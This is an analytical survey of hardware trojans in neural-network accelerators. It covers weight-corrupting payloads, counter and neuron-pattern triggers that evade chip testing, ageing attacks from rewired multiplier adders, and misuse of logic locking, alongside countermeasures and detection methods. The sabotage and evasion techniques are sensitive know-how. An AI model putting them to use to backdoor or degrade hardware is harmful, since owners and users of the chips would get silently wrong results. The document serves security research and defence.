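Two papers from 2026 describe ways to find the weights that do the most damage when a trojan changes them. Frman, Moulood and colleagues search by trial and error in *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They divide each layer's weights into groups of 100, change a whole group and measure the accuracy. If accuracy falls by more than half a percentage point, they split the group in half and test each half, and so on down to single weights. When the trigger fires, the trojan sets the chosen weights to zero or flips their signs.

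Over five test cases, zeroing weights reduced accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on average, and flipping their signs reduced it by 48.1 points. Frman and colleagues describe the attack as changing 5 to 7 weights, which is an average range; individual cases took between 2 and 12. The damage also varied widely. Flipping the signs of two weights lowered the accuracy of one classifier of clothing images from 92.7% to 12.8%, hardly better than guessing among ten classes. Zeroing 12 weights in another network for the same images reduced accuracy by only 5.7 points.

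Flipping a weight's sign probably does more harm than setting it to zero because it causes a larger error. If a weight w multiplies an activation a, setting w to zero subtracts wa from the sum, while flipping its sign subtracts 2wa.

The averages are probably too high. The search needs labeled data to measure accuracy, although the researchers assume that the attacker has none, and they used the same data to choose the weights and to score the attack. One of the five cases is a heart-disease dataset with only 61 test patients, so each patient accounts for 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights lowered accuracy by 9.3 points on average, a large drop for so few weights, which suggests that these networks were unusually fragile. The researchers ran the attack only in simulation.

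Large networks tolerate random changes much better, but a few well-chosen changes can still destroy their accuracy. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) tested 48 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. In many of them, flipping the signs of up to 100,000 random weights had no consistent effect on accuracy. But flipping the signs of two well-chosen weights in ResNet-50, a standard classifier with about 25 million weights, removed 99.8% of its accuracy.

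Galil and colleagues' method selects weights with large absolute values in the first layers, with at most one per kernel because two flips in the same kernel can partly cancel each other. A refined version also runs the network once on random input. Neither version needs real images, so an attacker who can read the weights does not need the labeled data that Frman and colleagues use. Galil and colleagues changed weights in memory and did not build a trojan, but a wrong weight does the same harm wherever the error began.

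The first layers were the most vulnerable. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact classifier, one flip in the first ten layers removed 93.9% of the accuracy, while one in the last ten removed 0.01%. Clements and Lao found the opposite for neurons, probably because weights are reused. An altered neuron makes one activation wrong, but an altered weight in the first layer makes its kernel wrong at every position in the image, which is 12,544 positions (112 by 112) in ResNet-50. The altered weight also affects every image, whereas Clements and Lao wanted to change the answer for only one.

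*Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, the other 2026 paper, by Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues, tests its trojans on real hardware. The researchers rank the weights by the partial derivative of the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. The derivative estimates how much the loss would grow if a weight changed slightly, so they can compare all the weights without testing each one. The estimate is less reliable for large changes, such as a flipped sign.

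They designed six trojans for LeNet-5, a small network originally built to read digits, and ran them on an FPGA. The trojans corrupt the weights gradually, and accuracy eventually fell to as low as 15.2%, a loss of up to 83.6 percentage points. IEEE, the engineering association, notes in a summary of the work that such an accelerator seems to function correctly while its accuracy drifts. An owner who noticed the decline might blame changes in the data. The ranking can also help designers by showing which weights most need protection. Galil and colleagues likewise found that guarding a small fraction of the sign bits made networks much harder to damage.

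### Shared circuits and small percentages

The number of altered neurons or weights is a poor guide to the size of a trojan. If a chip gives every neuron its own circuit, altering two neurons means altering two circuits, but in a systolic array, neurons share circuits. The fifth layer of the MNIST network that Clements and Lao attacked has 120 channels with 49 neurons each. One column of a weight-stationary array would compute all 49 neurons of a channel in turn, and later the neurons of other layers. To alter a single neuron, the trojan has to act only while the column is computing that neuron.

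Weights also share circuits, so in the earlier example of a 256 by 256 array, a trojan that flipped one register's sign bit throughout the layer would change the signs of 256 weights. Small FPGA designs can avoid this problem because engineers often build them for a single network.

Warnecke and colleagues describe a related difficulty that even an attacker who knows the network faces. The chip receives only part of the network at a time, with no information about where that part belongs. Their trojan therefore compares the incoming weights with a stored list to find the ones to replace. It replaces 30 weights in a traffic-sign classifier, which then labels stop signs with a certain mark as right-of-way signs. Those 30 weights are 0.069% of the total, so this network is also small, with about 43,000 weights.

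The published area overheads also have different baselines:

| Trojan | Added circuitry | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Grailoo and colleagues | about 0.2% on average | resources of a circuit for MNIST |
| *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* | 62 lookup tables (0.14%) | 44,704 lookup tables of an FPGA accelerator |
| Warnecke and colleagues | 0.24% | circuit of a commercial accelerator |
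| *HAMLOCK* | as little as 0.01% | area of a custom accelerator |
| Grimsholm and colleagues | at most 136 lookup tables (about 0.30%) | about 45,000 lookup tables of an FPGA accelerator |
| Frman and colleagues | 0.4% | estimated area of an accelerator in a 45-nanometer process |

Only the two lookup-table counts can be compared directly. Besides area, a tester can measure delay and power. The trojans of Grailoo and colleagues added about 2% to the circuit's delay and 3% to its dynamic power, so they might be easier to find by measuring power than by counting cells.

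The spiking accelerator used eight fewer flip-flops with the trojan than without it, presumably because the design software rearranged the rest of the circuit. A difference of a few dozen cells therefore proves little, even if a tester has a clean version for comparison. Warnecke and colleagues point out that no clean version exists if the designer or a supplier inserted the trojan.

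## A counter hidden in the last layer's matrix unit, and other triggers

An attacker with a damaging payload still has to keep it inactive while the buyer tests the chip. Ahmed and colleagues do this with a counter that counts only inferences, whatever the data. Their trojan, FINN-Tro, is named after FINN, the open-source compiler they tamper with. An attacker can use a counter without knowing anything about the network, but cannot use it to single out a particular image. Triggers that can single out an image need more circuitry or more knowledge, and some are more likely to activate by accident.

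### Four correct answers, then a wrong one

FINN builds a separate circuit, called a matrix-vector activation unit, for each layer. The trojan is inside the last unit, which produces the class scores. The trojan collects the scores in a buffer, alters them if the counter has reached its limit N, and passes them on.

The trojan acts on every N-th inference in periodic mode, and on the N-th inference and all later ones in persistent mode. Ahmed and colleagues set N to 5 and tried three payloads. One adds 255 to the score of class 3, another subtracts 255 from that score, stopping at zero, and the third swaps the scores of two classes. Their networks use one-bit weights and activations, and the last layer of the smaller network sums only 256 products per score, so adding 255 makes class 3 win for almost any image.

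They ran a four-layer network for MNIST digits and a twelve-layer network for CIFAR-10 photographs on a small FPGA board. Without the trojan, the networks classified 92.96% and 84.19% of the images correctly. The table shows the accuracy with the trojan, along with a prediction for the periodic mode.

| Payload | Network | Persistent | Periodic, predicted | Periodic, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
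| Force class 3 | MNIST | 10.12% | 76.39% | 76.20% |
| Force class 3 | CIFAR-10 | 10.00% | 69.35% | 69.80% |
| Swap two classes | MNIST | 74.74% | 89.32% | 89.67% |
| Swap two classes | CIFAR-10 | 68.97% | 81.15% | 81.38% |
| Suppress class 3 | MNIST | 84.33% | 91.23% | 91.43% |
| Suppress class 3 | CIFAR-10 | 78.84% | 83.12% | 83.29% |

In periodic mode, the network classifies four-fifths of the images with its normal accuracy and one-fifth with its persistent-mode accuracy. If the trojan forces class 3, the MNIST network should score 0.8 × 92.96 + 0.2 × 10.12, or about 76.4%, and Ahmed and colleagues measured 76.20%. All six predictions calculated this way are within half a percentage point of the measurements. The remaining differences probably depend on which images are in every fifth position.

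The persistent results are also about as expected. A classifier that always answers "3" is right for the tenth of the images that show a 3. Swapping two of the ten classes should remove about a fifth of the correct answers, or 18.6 points on MNIST, and the measured loss is 18.2. Suppressing class 3 should remove up to a tenth of the correct answers. Accuracy fell by 8.6 points on MNIST but only 5.4 on CIFAR-10, probably because class 3 in CIFAR-10 is cats, which classifiers often get wrong anyway.

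In the MNIST design, the trojan increased lookup tables by at most 6.71% and flip-flops by at most 7.49%. In the larger CIFAR-10 design, it increased them by at most 2.50% and 3.98%. The MNIST increase amounts to 850 to 922 lookup tables, many more than the 62 and 136 used by other researchers' FPGA trojans. The counter adds little, since counting to five takes only three flip-flops. Most of the extra circuitry is probably the buffer and the logic that reassembles the scores.

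Some of the variation in these figures comes from the design software. In the CIFAR-10 design, the trojan that forces class 3 added 211 lookup tables in periodic mode and 635 in persistent mode, although the two modes differ only in a small part of the trigger. Estimated power changed by no more than 11 milliwatts and was slightly lower than in the clean design in ten of the twelve trojaned designs, so a buyer could not find this trojan by looking for higher power consumption.

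### A check that never reaches five

FINN has its own check for build errors, described on the *Command Line Entry* page of its manual. The user supplies a test input and the output that the network should produce for it. FINN runs the input through the design at chosen stages of the build and compares the results with the expected output.

FINN's *Builder*, another page of the manual, lists five such stages, all optional. Three run the network in Python before FINN has generated any hardware code, so the trojan does not exist yet. The other two simulate the generated C++ code or the assembled circuit. According to FINN's *Functional Verification*, these simulations usually run the network one layer at a time. They can therefore include the sabotaged unit, but a single input only raises the counter to one.

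Ahmed and colleagues write that the check supports only one input and resets the design each time. The manual, however, only recommends using a single input, because simulating the circuit can take a long time. If the reset happens before every run, repeating the check does not help, because the counter restarts from zero. FINN can also simulate several inputs in a row, but it does this to measure speed and does not compare the answers.

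An ordinary test batch run on the finished chip, however, would expose a counter of five. If a tester runs ten images through the persistent version that forces class 3, the chip outputs "3" from the fifth image on. Over a batch of 1,000 images, the periodic version lowers the MNIST network's accuracy by about 17 points, while chance alone would change it by less than one.

The mildest version, which suppresses class 3 on every fifth inference, is harder to notice. It lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 0.90 points, while accuracy measured on 1,000 images varies by about 1.2 points from sampling alone. A tester who only compares the accuracy with an expected figure could miss the trojan. Comparing each answer with the software model's answer would reveal it, because the integer arithmetic should give identical results on every run. In an average batch of 1,000 images, the chip would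 misclassify at least nine that the software classifies correctly.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a larger N. A counter with 30 flip-flops counts to about a billion, and one with 40 counts to about a trillion. At the speed they measured for MNIST, roughly 738,000 images per second, the smaller counter would fill in 24 minutes and the larger in 17 days. The CIFAR-10 network processes only about 2,000 images per second, so the same counters would take 6 days and 17 years. An attacker who doesn't know how heavily the owner will use the chip can't predict when the attack will start.

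*HAMLOCK* suggests a backdoor in a self-driving car that acts only after a certain mileage and whose effects would be hard to tell apart from wear. An ordinary counter loses its count when the power goes off, so this one would need memory that keeps its contents while the car is parked. An attacker can also use ageing as the delay, by making part of the circuit wear out early.

### A value on some wires

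*An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) divides triggers into combinational and sequential ones. A combinational trigger fires when certain signals have certain values at the same moment. A sequential trigger fires after a series of events over several clock cycles, so it has to remember how far the series has got. Counters are sequential, but *TroPUF* (2026), a study of trojans in circuits that give each chip a unique fingerprint, notes that a counter is independent of the data. A tester can therefore set it off only by running enough inputs, whatever their values.

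The simplest combinational trigger in a MAC is a rare pair of operands, such as a particular weight and a particular activation. It needs little more than a comparator, but to trigger it on demand, the attacker has to make that pair occur. Someone who supplies the image controls the activations in the first layer, but activations in later layers also depend on all the weights before them. *TroPUF* also tests a variant that combines parts of the input into a short code and compares the code with a stored constant. This makes the condition harder to recognize in the circuit, but the attacker still has to supply a matching input.

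*HAMLOCK* avoids the problem of later layers by altering up to three neurons to respond to a mark on the image. In an unaltered network, no single neuron separates marked images from unmarked ones cleanly enough for a small circuit to rely on. The activations for the two kinds of image overlapped even in a test on a network with a conventional backdoor.

In the simplest version, the attacker chooses a neuron in the first layer and sets all its weights outside the mark to zero, so it no longer responds to the rest of the image. The attacker then adjusts the mark or the remaining weights for the strongest response. Shifting the neuron's bias makes its sum positive for marked images and negative for practically all others, so the trigger only has to read the sign bit.

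The other version uses three neurons in three randomly chosen layers and reads their exponents. In FP32, an exponent field of 130 or more means the number is at least 2¹³⁰⁻¹²⁷ = 8 in magnitude, so the trigger only needs to compare 8 of each neuron's 32 bits. It activates only if all three exponents exceed their thresholds, because unmarked images sometimes push one exponent over its threshold but very rarely all three. The payload then raises the exponent of the score for the attacker's chosen class.

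The attack succeeded on every marked image in all four test sets with one altered neuron, and on 93% to 100% of marked images with three. The altered networks lost up to 2.8 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet and less on the other sets. The tools for finding backdoors in software did not detect the change.

Synthesized for a 45-nanometer process, the circuit takes up 71 square micrometers for one neuron and 100 for three. That is less than a tenth of the area of the 8-bit MAC in *WrapNet*, even though that MAC used a finer process. The three-neuron circuit takes up about 0.1% of the area of the smallest accelerator in the study and 0.004% of the largest. It increased the smallest accelerator's power by 3.4%. *HAMLOCK* describes the trojan as practically impossible to detect, but the researchers ran no hardware tests to detect it.

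This circuit can combine conditions in ways that a software-only backdoor could not easily match. In one experiment, the trojan acted every time two marks appeared together and never when only one was present. In Help Net Security's June 2026 report, *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, says he expects the trigger to carry over to language models. His group is still working on this, and the published results cover only image classifiers.

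### Sequences, pictures and outside signals

A sequence of values is less likely to occur by chance than any one of them. *HAMLOCK* proposes a version that requires several different marks in a fixed order, and the slow multiplier of Ghandali and colleagues is triggered only by two particular multiplications in a row. But the attacker has to control the order. If the chip serves many users at once, other people's inputs may come between the attacker's, and a trigger that requires consecutive events would have to start again.

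A trigger can also respond to a feature of the whole image without any change to the network. In *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used a fractal, a pattern that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales and is rare in natural photographs. Their circuit divides the incoming image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, reduces each pixel to black or white and counts the blocks that closely resemble a reference block. The trojan activates if the count is high enough. The trigger still worked when they added noise to the image or rotated and cropped it. These changes would defeat a trigger that depends on exact pixel values in fixed places.

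Hu and colleagues put the trojan in the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the accelerator and its memory. All the pieces of the image pass through it, whereas a single MAC receives only one number at a time. The trojan added 0.00024% to the accelerator's area with a payload that causes arbitrary errors, and 0.0006% with one that forces a chosen answer. It does not change the arithmetic, but a payload in the array could use the same trigger if the attacker controlled both circuits and could run a wire between them.

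A trigger that uses an outside signal doesn't have to detect anything in the data. *Hu-Fu* describes the simplest version as a single wire connected to a pin of the chip. Ordinary data cannot activate this pin, whatever network the chip runs. *Hu-Fu* also mentions triggers that respond to the supply voltage or to a sensor. *HAMLOCK* objects that outside triggers require physical access to the device during the attack, so they would hardly work against a machine in a distant data center. A chip with locked logic has a similar mechanism built in, because it computes incorrectly whenever it receives the wrong key.

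Hu and colleagues consider triggers based on events inside the circuit too hard to control precisely. The objection is fair if the attacker wants a particular image to fail at a particular time. It matters much less if the attacker only wants the chip to become unreliable after delivery, because a counter is precise enough for that.

### How often a trigger acts by accident

For uniform random data, the average time between accidental matches is

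T = 2ᵏ / (f × n)

where k is the number of bits that have to match, f the number of clock cycles per second and n the number of MACs with the trigger. The table assumes a clock of 700 MHz and independent data at every MAC.

| Bits that must match | One MAC | 65,536 MACs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 94 microseconds | about every clock cycle |
| 32 | 6.1 seconds | 94 microseconds |
| 48 | 4.7 days | 6.1 seconds |
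| 64 | 835 years | 4.7 days |

A pair of 8-bit operands has only 16 bits, so a trigger that reads one pair would fire more than 10,000 times a second at a single MAC. It could match 64 bits by reading eight activations in a row, but it would need registers to store the earlier ones. A 64-bit match would occur once in 835 years at one MAC. If the attacker builds the trigger into the MAC design and the array contains 65,536 copies, a match would occur somewhere in the array every 4.7 days on average. The copies also multiply the added area by 65,536, so an attacker has two reasons to put the trigger in only one element.

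The data are not independent, though. In a weight-stationary array, each activation passes through all 256 elements of a row, so a trigger that reads only activations receives 256 different data streams, not 65,536. An accidental match would then occur about once in 3.3 years.

Real operands are also far from uniform, and many are zero. Suppose ReLU sets half of the activations to zero, independently of one another. A run of eight zeros, which is a 64-bit match, then occurs once in 256 cycles, or 2.7 million times a second at one MAC. Some nonzero patterns are also more common than they would be in uniform data. If the activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30, eight consecutive values of exactly 30 would occur about once in 2.5 years, compared with once in 835 years for uniform data.

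Odetola, Khalid and colleagues (2021), in *FeSHI*, base their trigger on how a layer's outputs are distributed on real data. They assume that the owner splits a network over several FPGAs and gives the attacker only some of the middle layers and sample data for testing them. The outputs of the layers they examined roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker chooses a narrow range more than three standard deviations from the mean, and the trojan acts when an output falls within it.

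The first layer of the digit classifier produces 3,456 values for each image. The trigger can monitor all of them, the 576 values of one channel, or a single value. Monitoring more values takes more circuitry and makes the trigger act more often. If the values follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. A trigger that accepted all of these would act on about one image in 370 if it monitored a single value, but if it monitored all 3,456, an average of about nine would qualify in each image. To act on only one image in ten, the full version needs a range so narrow that each value has only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of falling into it, assuming the values are independent.

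Odetola and colleagues allow the trojan to fire on up to 10% of images. At 10%, a test batch of 1,000 images would set it off about 100 times, as often as a periodic counter with N = 10. They make the trigger harder to trace by storing five ranges and using a value from each image to choose which one applies. This would hinder a tester who has guessed one of the ranges, but a tester could still detect wrong answers by comparing the outputs with the software model's.

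Clements and Lao allow close matches to their pattern of activations as well as exact ones, so the trigger can still fire if the attacker's image changes slightly before it reaches the chip. But each extra pattern accepted raises the chance that the trigger fires by accident. If a trigger reads 64 bits and tolerates one wrong bit, it accepts 65 patterns instead of one, and the expected time before an accidental match on uniform data falls from 835 years to about 13.

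### Acting in one layer only

FINN gives the last layer its own circuit, so the counter trojan placed there doesn't need to detect when that layer is running. In a systolic array, the last layer runs on the same processing elements as all the others. A trigger that targets only the last layer therefore has to detect where one inference ends and the next begins, and track how far the current one has progressed.

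Warnecke and colleagues' trojan uses a stored list of memory addresses to recognize the blocks of data that contain the target weights. The software stores the weights in a different order from the one in the compiled file, so the researchers had to find the addresses by loading known test patterns and seeing where they ended up. If the owner recompiled the network and the weights moved, the list could become useless.

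Hu and colleagues infer the layer from memory traffic, without needing to know the network. Their accelerators hold results on the chip until the buffer is full, so a burst of writes usually means that a layer is about to end. To recognize the last layer, they compute the ratio of reads to writes. For example, a final layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs reads about 4.1 million numbers, nearly all of them weights, and writes 1,000, a ratio of about 4,100. The first layer of the next inference might read an image of 150,000 values and 9,000 weights and write 800,000 activations, a ratio of 0.2. The ratio falls by a factor of about 20,000 between these two layers. Between most other layers it falls by less than a factor of 2, so they set the threshold at 2,000. In simulations of three accelerators, the method found the last layer of several common image classifiers.

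A circuit inside the multiplier array receives neither the addresses nor the memory traffic. It could count how often the array loads new weights, but a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 256 loads on a 256 by 256 array. The number of loads before the target layer depends on the network and on how the compiler divides it. An attacker who knows neither would have to take a signal from the control circuits or choose a pattern of activations that rarely occurs outside the target layer.

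*HAMLOCK* solves this problem through the compiler, which decides which processing element computes which neuron on an accelerator that runs many different networks. An attacker who controls the compiler can assign the altered neurons to the few elements that contain the trojan. *HAMLOCK* assumes, as Ahmed and colleagues do, that the attacker has access to the software as well as the circuit and therefore has little left to infer.

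Without that access, language models would be harder targets than image classifiers. Most of their layers repeat the same block with different weights, so each block's memory traffic should look much like the next one's. A trojan could probably still recognize the end of the network, but it would have to count blocks to act in a particular one, such as the tenth.

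## Swapped adder inputs that wear a multiplier out

Chips slow down as their transistors age, so an attacker who makes part of a chip age faster needs no counter or other trigger circuit. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes how to do this by swapping wires inside a multiplier. The altered multiplier has the same gates and gives the same products when new, but after a few years some of its signals arrive too late for the clock. By contrast, the slow multiplier of Ghandali and colleagues makes errors from the first day.

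### Three inputs in any order

A multiplier works much as people do in long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, using one AND gate per pair, and adds up these partial products. Full adders, small circuits that take three bits and return a sum bit and a carry bit, do most of the adding. If two inputs are 1 and the third is 0, the sum bit is 0 and the carry bit is 1, whichever input is the 0. Swapping two input wires of a full adder therefore never changes the result, so equivalence checking, a formal proof that two circuits compute the same function, would accept the swap.

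Swapping an adder's inputs changes which transistors receive which signal, and some signals are 0 more often than others. Suppose all the operand bits are random. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so a partial product is 0 three-quarters of the time. If an adder combines two partial products made from four different bits, the carry is 1 only when all four bits are 1, so it is 0 in 15 of 16 cases. The sum bit is 0 in 10 of 16. An adder further along can receive all three kinds of signal, and whoever draws the wiring chooses which input receives each one.

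### Why a zero ages a transistor

A PMOS transistor, one of the two types in ordinary digital chips, switches on when its gate signal is 0. While it is on, the voltage across the gate creates defects where the silicon meets the insulating layer, and these defects trap charge. This raises the threshold voltage, the voltage the transistor needs to switch on, and makes it switch more slowly. Engineers call this effect negative bias temperature instability (NBTI). Heat accelerates it, and part of the damage reverses when the signal returns to 1.

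Wu and Marculescu (2009), in *Joint Logic Restructuring and Pin Reordering against NBTI-Induced Performance Degradation*, use a simple formula for the rise in threshold voltage:

ΔV = b × (α × t)ⁿ

where t is the time in use, α the share of that time the input spends at 0, b a constant, and n about one-sixth. Under this formula, more than half of the rise over four years happens in the first month.

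Wu and Marculescu exchanged wires to protect circuits, reducing the time that transistors on the slowest paths spent under stress. This recovered an average of 56% of the speed that the circuits would otherwise have lost to NBTI. Like the attack, their method added no gates. An unusual order of inputs therefore doesn't prove sabotage, since an honest designer may have chosen it to slow ageing.

### Simulated multipliers

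Heidary and Joardar assume that the attacker is a foundry or a supplier of circuit designs, and that another company tests the finished chips. They simulated two kinds of multiplier in a 22-nanometer process but did not build either. The array multiplier adds the partial products row by row, while the Wallace tree adds many of them in parallel.

The researchers chose which adders to rewire by simulating how the slowest paths would age with different input orders and picking the changes that added the most delay. This requires the circuit and an estimate of how often its input bits are 0, but not the neural network. Rewiring every adder on the slowest path added 29% to the delay of an 8-bit array multiplier after four years, compared with normal ageing, and 48% to that of a Wallace tree. Rewiring only the most vulnerable quarter of those adders still added 10% and 19%, respectively.

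Larger multipliers slowed down more, even when the attacker rewired the same share of their adders:

| Multiplier, with 10% of its adders rewired | Extra delay after one year | Extra delay after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 6-bit array | 5% | 9% |
| 16-bit array | 11% | 20% |
| 6-bit Wallace tree | 16% | 25% |
| 16-bit Wallace tree | 30% | 49% |

These figures assume identical transistors and evenly mixed inputs. Heidary and Joardar varied both in 50,000 further simulations. The slowdown persisted, reaching 13% for the 8-bit array multiplier and 26% for the Wallace tree after one year.

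They then set a time limit equal to the delay of an untampered multiplier after four years of worst-case normal ageing, and counted the operand pairs that would exceed it. For the 8-bit array multiplier, 3% of pairs were late after four years if the attacker had rewired only the slowest path, and 16% if the attacker had rewired every adder. In the 16-bit version, 35% were late. Two earlier ageing trojans reached 7% and 2% in the same comparison, and the one that reached 7% needs extra circuits.

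Heidary and Joardar count every late pair as an error, which probably overstates the damage. As Mashburn, Knechtel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores*, a register that receives a signal too late keeps its old bit. If the old bit equals the new one, the result is still correct.

### Accuracy after four years

The neural networks kept their accuracy at first because the timing margin absorbed the slowdown. After four years, convolutional networks, the usual kind of image classifier, had lost an average of 51 percentage points of accuracy. A graph network that classified chemical compounds had lost 26 points, and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, had lost 14 or 15 (the paper gives both figures). The largest loss for any network was 64 points.

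With 8-bit multipliers, rewiring only the slowest path lowered the accuracy of the image classifier Darknet by 40 points, compared with 55 for rewiring everything. The networks lost more accuracy at lower precision. With only the slowest path rewired, another classifier, VGG11, fell from 82% to 22% with 6-bit multipliers and from 86% to 56% with 16-bit ones.

The transformer result comes from a single model, BERT, which classified sentences as positive or negative. Heidary and Joardar suggest that BERT lost less accuracy because the task is simple and has only two classes, and they expect larger losses on harder language tasks. Guessing between two classes gives about 50% accuracy, so a model that starts at 90% can lose only 40 points before it is guessing, while a ten-class image classifier can lose 80. The graph network's task also has two classes, so if the network started at about 75%,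 a loss of 26 points would have reduced it to guessing, which may make it the worst affected by that measure.

*The Effect of Asymmetric Transistor Aging on Systolic Arrays* (Ramadan, Shomron and Gabbay, 2025) reports simulations of uneven natural ageing. A vision transformer lost almost 90% of its accuracy when about 0.8% of events failed, while ResNet-18, a convolutional network, lost 32% to 50% with a failure rate below 1%. These results give no reason to think that transformers resist ageing better.

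The number format probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. Heidary and Joardar rewired the part of a floating-point multiplier that multiplies the fractions and left the signs and exponents alone, so a wrong product keeps its sign and roughly its size. *Reliability-Aware Quantization for Anti-Aging NPUs* (Salamin, Zervakis and colleagues, 2021) reports that late bits do more harm in an integer multiplier because they tend to be the most significant ones. In its tests, flipping one of the top two bits in one of every 2,000 multiplications reduced the accuracy of three image classifiers to an unacceptable level. The same attack on an integer accelerator could therefore need far fewer errors to do similar damage.

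### How much wear can rewiring add?

The simulated slowdown depends heavily on the ageing model. If rewiring raises the share of time a signal spends at 0 from 50% to 99%, the threshold shift increases by only 12% in Wu and Marculescu's formula. The shift more than doubles in the formula Mashburn and colleagues use, where it is proportional to (α / (1 − α))ⁿ, with the same n.

The effect on speed follows from another formula that Mashburn and colleagues give, in which a gate's delay is proportional to

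1 / (V − V_th)¹·³

where V is the supply voltage and V_th the threshold voltage. Heidary and Joardar's multipliers run at 0.8 volts with a threshold of 0.45. If normal ageing raises the threshold by 50 millivolts, a gate becomes 22% slower. With the rewired inputs, it becomes 25% slower under the milder formula and 61% slower under the steeper one. The attack therefore adds 3 percentage points or 39, depending on the formula. Treating a whole path as one gate is crude, but the comparison shows how much depends on the choice of model.

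Salamin and colleagues calibrated their transistor model to measurements from Intel's 14-nanometer process. Even with every transistor at its maximum ten-year wear of 50 millivolts, their multiply-accumulate unit needed a margin of only 23%. If 50 millivolts is the true maximum, rewiring could not slow that unit further, because it can at most keep an input at 0 all the time.

Heidary and Joardar's 2025 version of the attack, *Aging Attack on Systolic Array-based AI accelerators via NBTI-Induced Aging*, reports a 72% increase in delay after four years. By the formula above, that would require a shift of about 120 millivolts. The 2025 paper also reports an average accuracy loss of 66%, compared with 38 points across all the networks in the 2026 paper. Chips made with different processes age differently, but the larger slowdowns need confirmation on real chips.

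### When the errors start

An attacker would also struggle to predict when the errors will begin. If the threshold shift grows with the sixth root of time, the time to reach a given shift is inversely proportional to the sixth power of the ageing rate. If the attacker expects the first errors after two years, they would begin after 3.8 years in a chip that ages 10% more slowly than expected, and after 1.1 years in one that ages 10% faster.

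Temperature alone could cause such a difference, and it varies even within a chip. *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (Grinshpun, Ramadan and Gabbay, 2026) simulated a signal path between two modules that differed by 15 °C. The path just met its deadline when new, but after ageing it missed by up to 41.5 picoseconds, about 4% of the clock period. The owner's workload also matters, because it determines how long each input stays at 0.

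The attacker who rewires the multiplier also cannot control which wrong answer the network produces. Ageing attacks through software can be more precise. Mashburn and colleagues designed a program that wears out a chosen path in a processor's multiply-add unit, so that a chosen bit of another user's results eventually goes wrong. In simulation, the program shortened the path's life by a factor of up to 7.1. Under the sixth-power rule, a reduction that large takes only 39% more wear than normal.

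An earlier software attack, *MAGIC* (Karimi, Kanuparthi and colleagues, 2015), slowed one stage of a simulated processor by 10.92% in a month and 16.8% in six months, exceeding the usual ageing margin of 5% to 10%. Both attacks require someone to run a program on the victim's machine for a long time, whereas the rewired multiplier wears out under the owner's ordinary work.

### Margins, sensors and slower clocks

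Heidary and Joardar tested only one countermeasure against their attack, the fixed margin for four years of normal ageing. It delayed the errors but did not prevent them. A margin that assumes maximum wear on every transistor should also cover rewiring, but it slows the chip from the first day. With the 23% margin of Salamin and colleagues, a chip that could run at 1,000 MHz when new would have to run at 813 MHz.

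Ageing sensors detect when a signal arrives too close to the next clock tick. Designers usually put them only on the slowest paths, according to Mashburn and colleagues, because they take up area and power. This attack targets the slowest paths, so the sensors have a good chance of catching it. If a supplier rewired the design that all the multipliers share, sensors in a few multipliers might be enough, but those sensors could miss a foundry's change to a single multiplier.

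A slower clock gives late signals time to arrive. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which slowing the clock improved the accuracy of aged hardware. For the 8-bit array multiplier with 29% extra delay, lengthening the clock period by at most 29% would make the products correct again. The owner would lose speed instead of accuracy, but would first have to recognize ageing as the cause.

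Salamin and colleagues keep the clock speed unchanged and gradually reduce the precision of the numbers, which shortens the multiplier's carry chains. This lowered the accuracy of ten image classifiers by an average of 3% at the wear they expect after ten years.

Heidary and Joardar also designed a defence, described in *Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations* (2026), that uses the fact that (−a) × (−b) = a × b. A small circuit reverses both signs whenever this relieves the most worn transistors. In simulation, this extended a multiplier's life by up to 75%. With random differences between transistors, a version that added 4.4% to the area extended the life of an 8-bit array multiplier by 57%. They tested the defence only against natural ageing, and a rewired multiplier may wear out in places that the circuit does not protect.

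A tester could also age sample chips on purpose before buying the rest. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) applies this approach to trojans in general. Lowering the supply voltage afterwards makes the wear easier to see. With the same delay formula and a threshold shift of 25 millivolts, a gate slows by 10% at 0.8 volts but by 27% at 0.6. Sarmadi and colleagues report that a related method, which compares a chip's errors with those of a simulated clean one, detected trojans with an accuracy above 95%. It might also find a foundry's rewiring, but if the supplier did the rewiring, the design files used for the simulation would already contain it.

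## Tampered units for sigmoid, GELU, softmax and normalization

A foundry can sabotage a chip protected by logic locking without adding or rewiring anything. Designers use logic locking to guard against foundries that copy a circuit or make extra chips to sell on the side. They add gates that depend on a secret key, which the foundry never learns, so parts of the chip work correctly only with the right key. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used locking as an attack in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*. They locked the nonlinear function of a single hardware neuron and searched for a wrong key that would make the chip fail on one class of images. In three simulated networks, the keys they found reduced accuracy on the chosen class by 37 to 79 percentage points.

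### The wrong key

A locked circuit with a wrong key gives wrong outputs for a fixed set of inputs. Designers keep this set small because an attacker can rule out wrong keys by comparing the locked circuit's outputs with those of a working chip, and this takes more comparisons when each wrong key corrupts fewer inputs. In two well-known schemes, a wrong key of k bits corrupts only one input in 2ᵏ. A chip with a wrong key can therefore work almost perfectly, which is useful to someone hiding a trojan.

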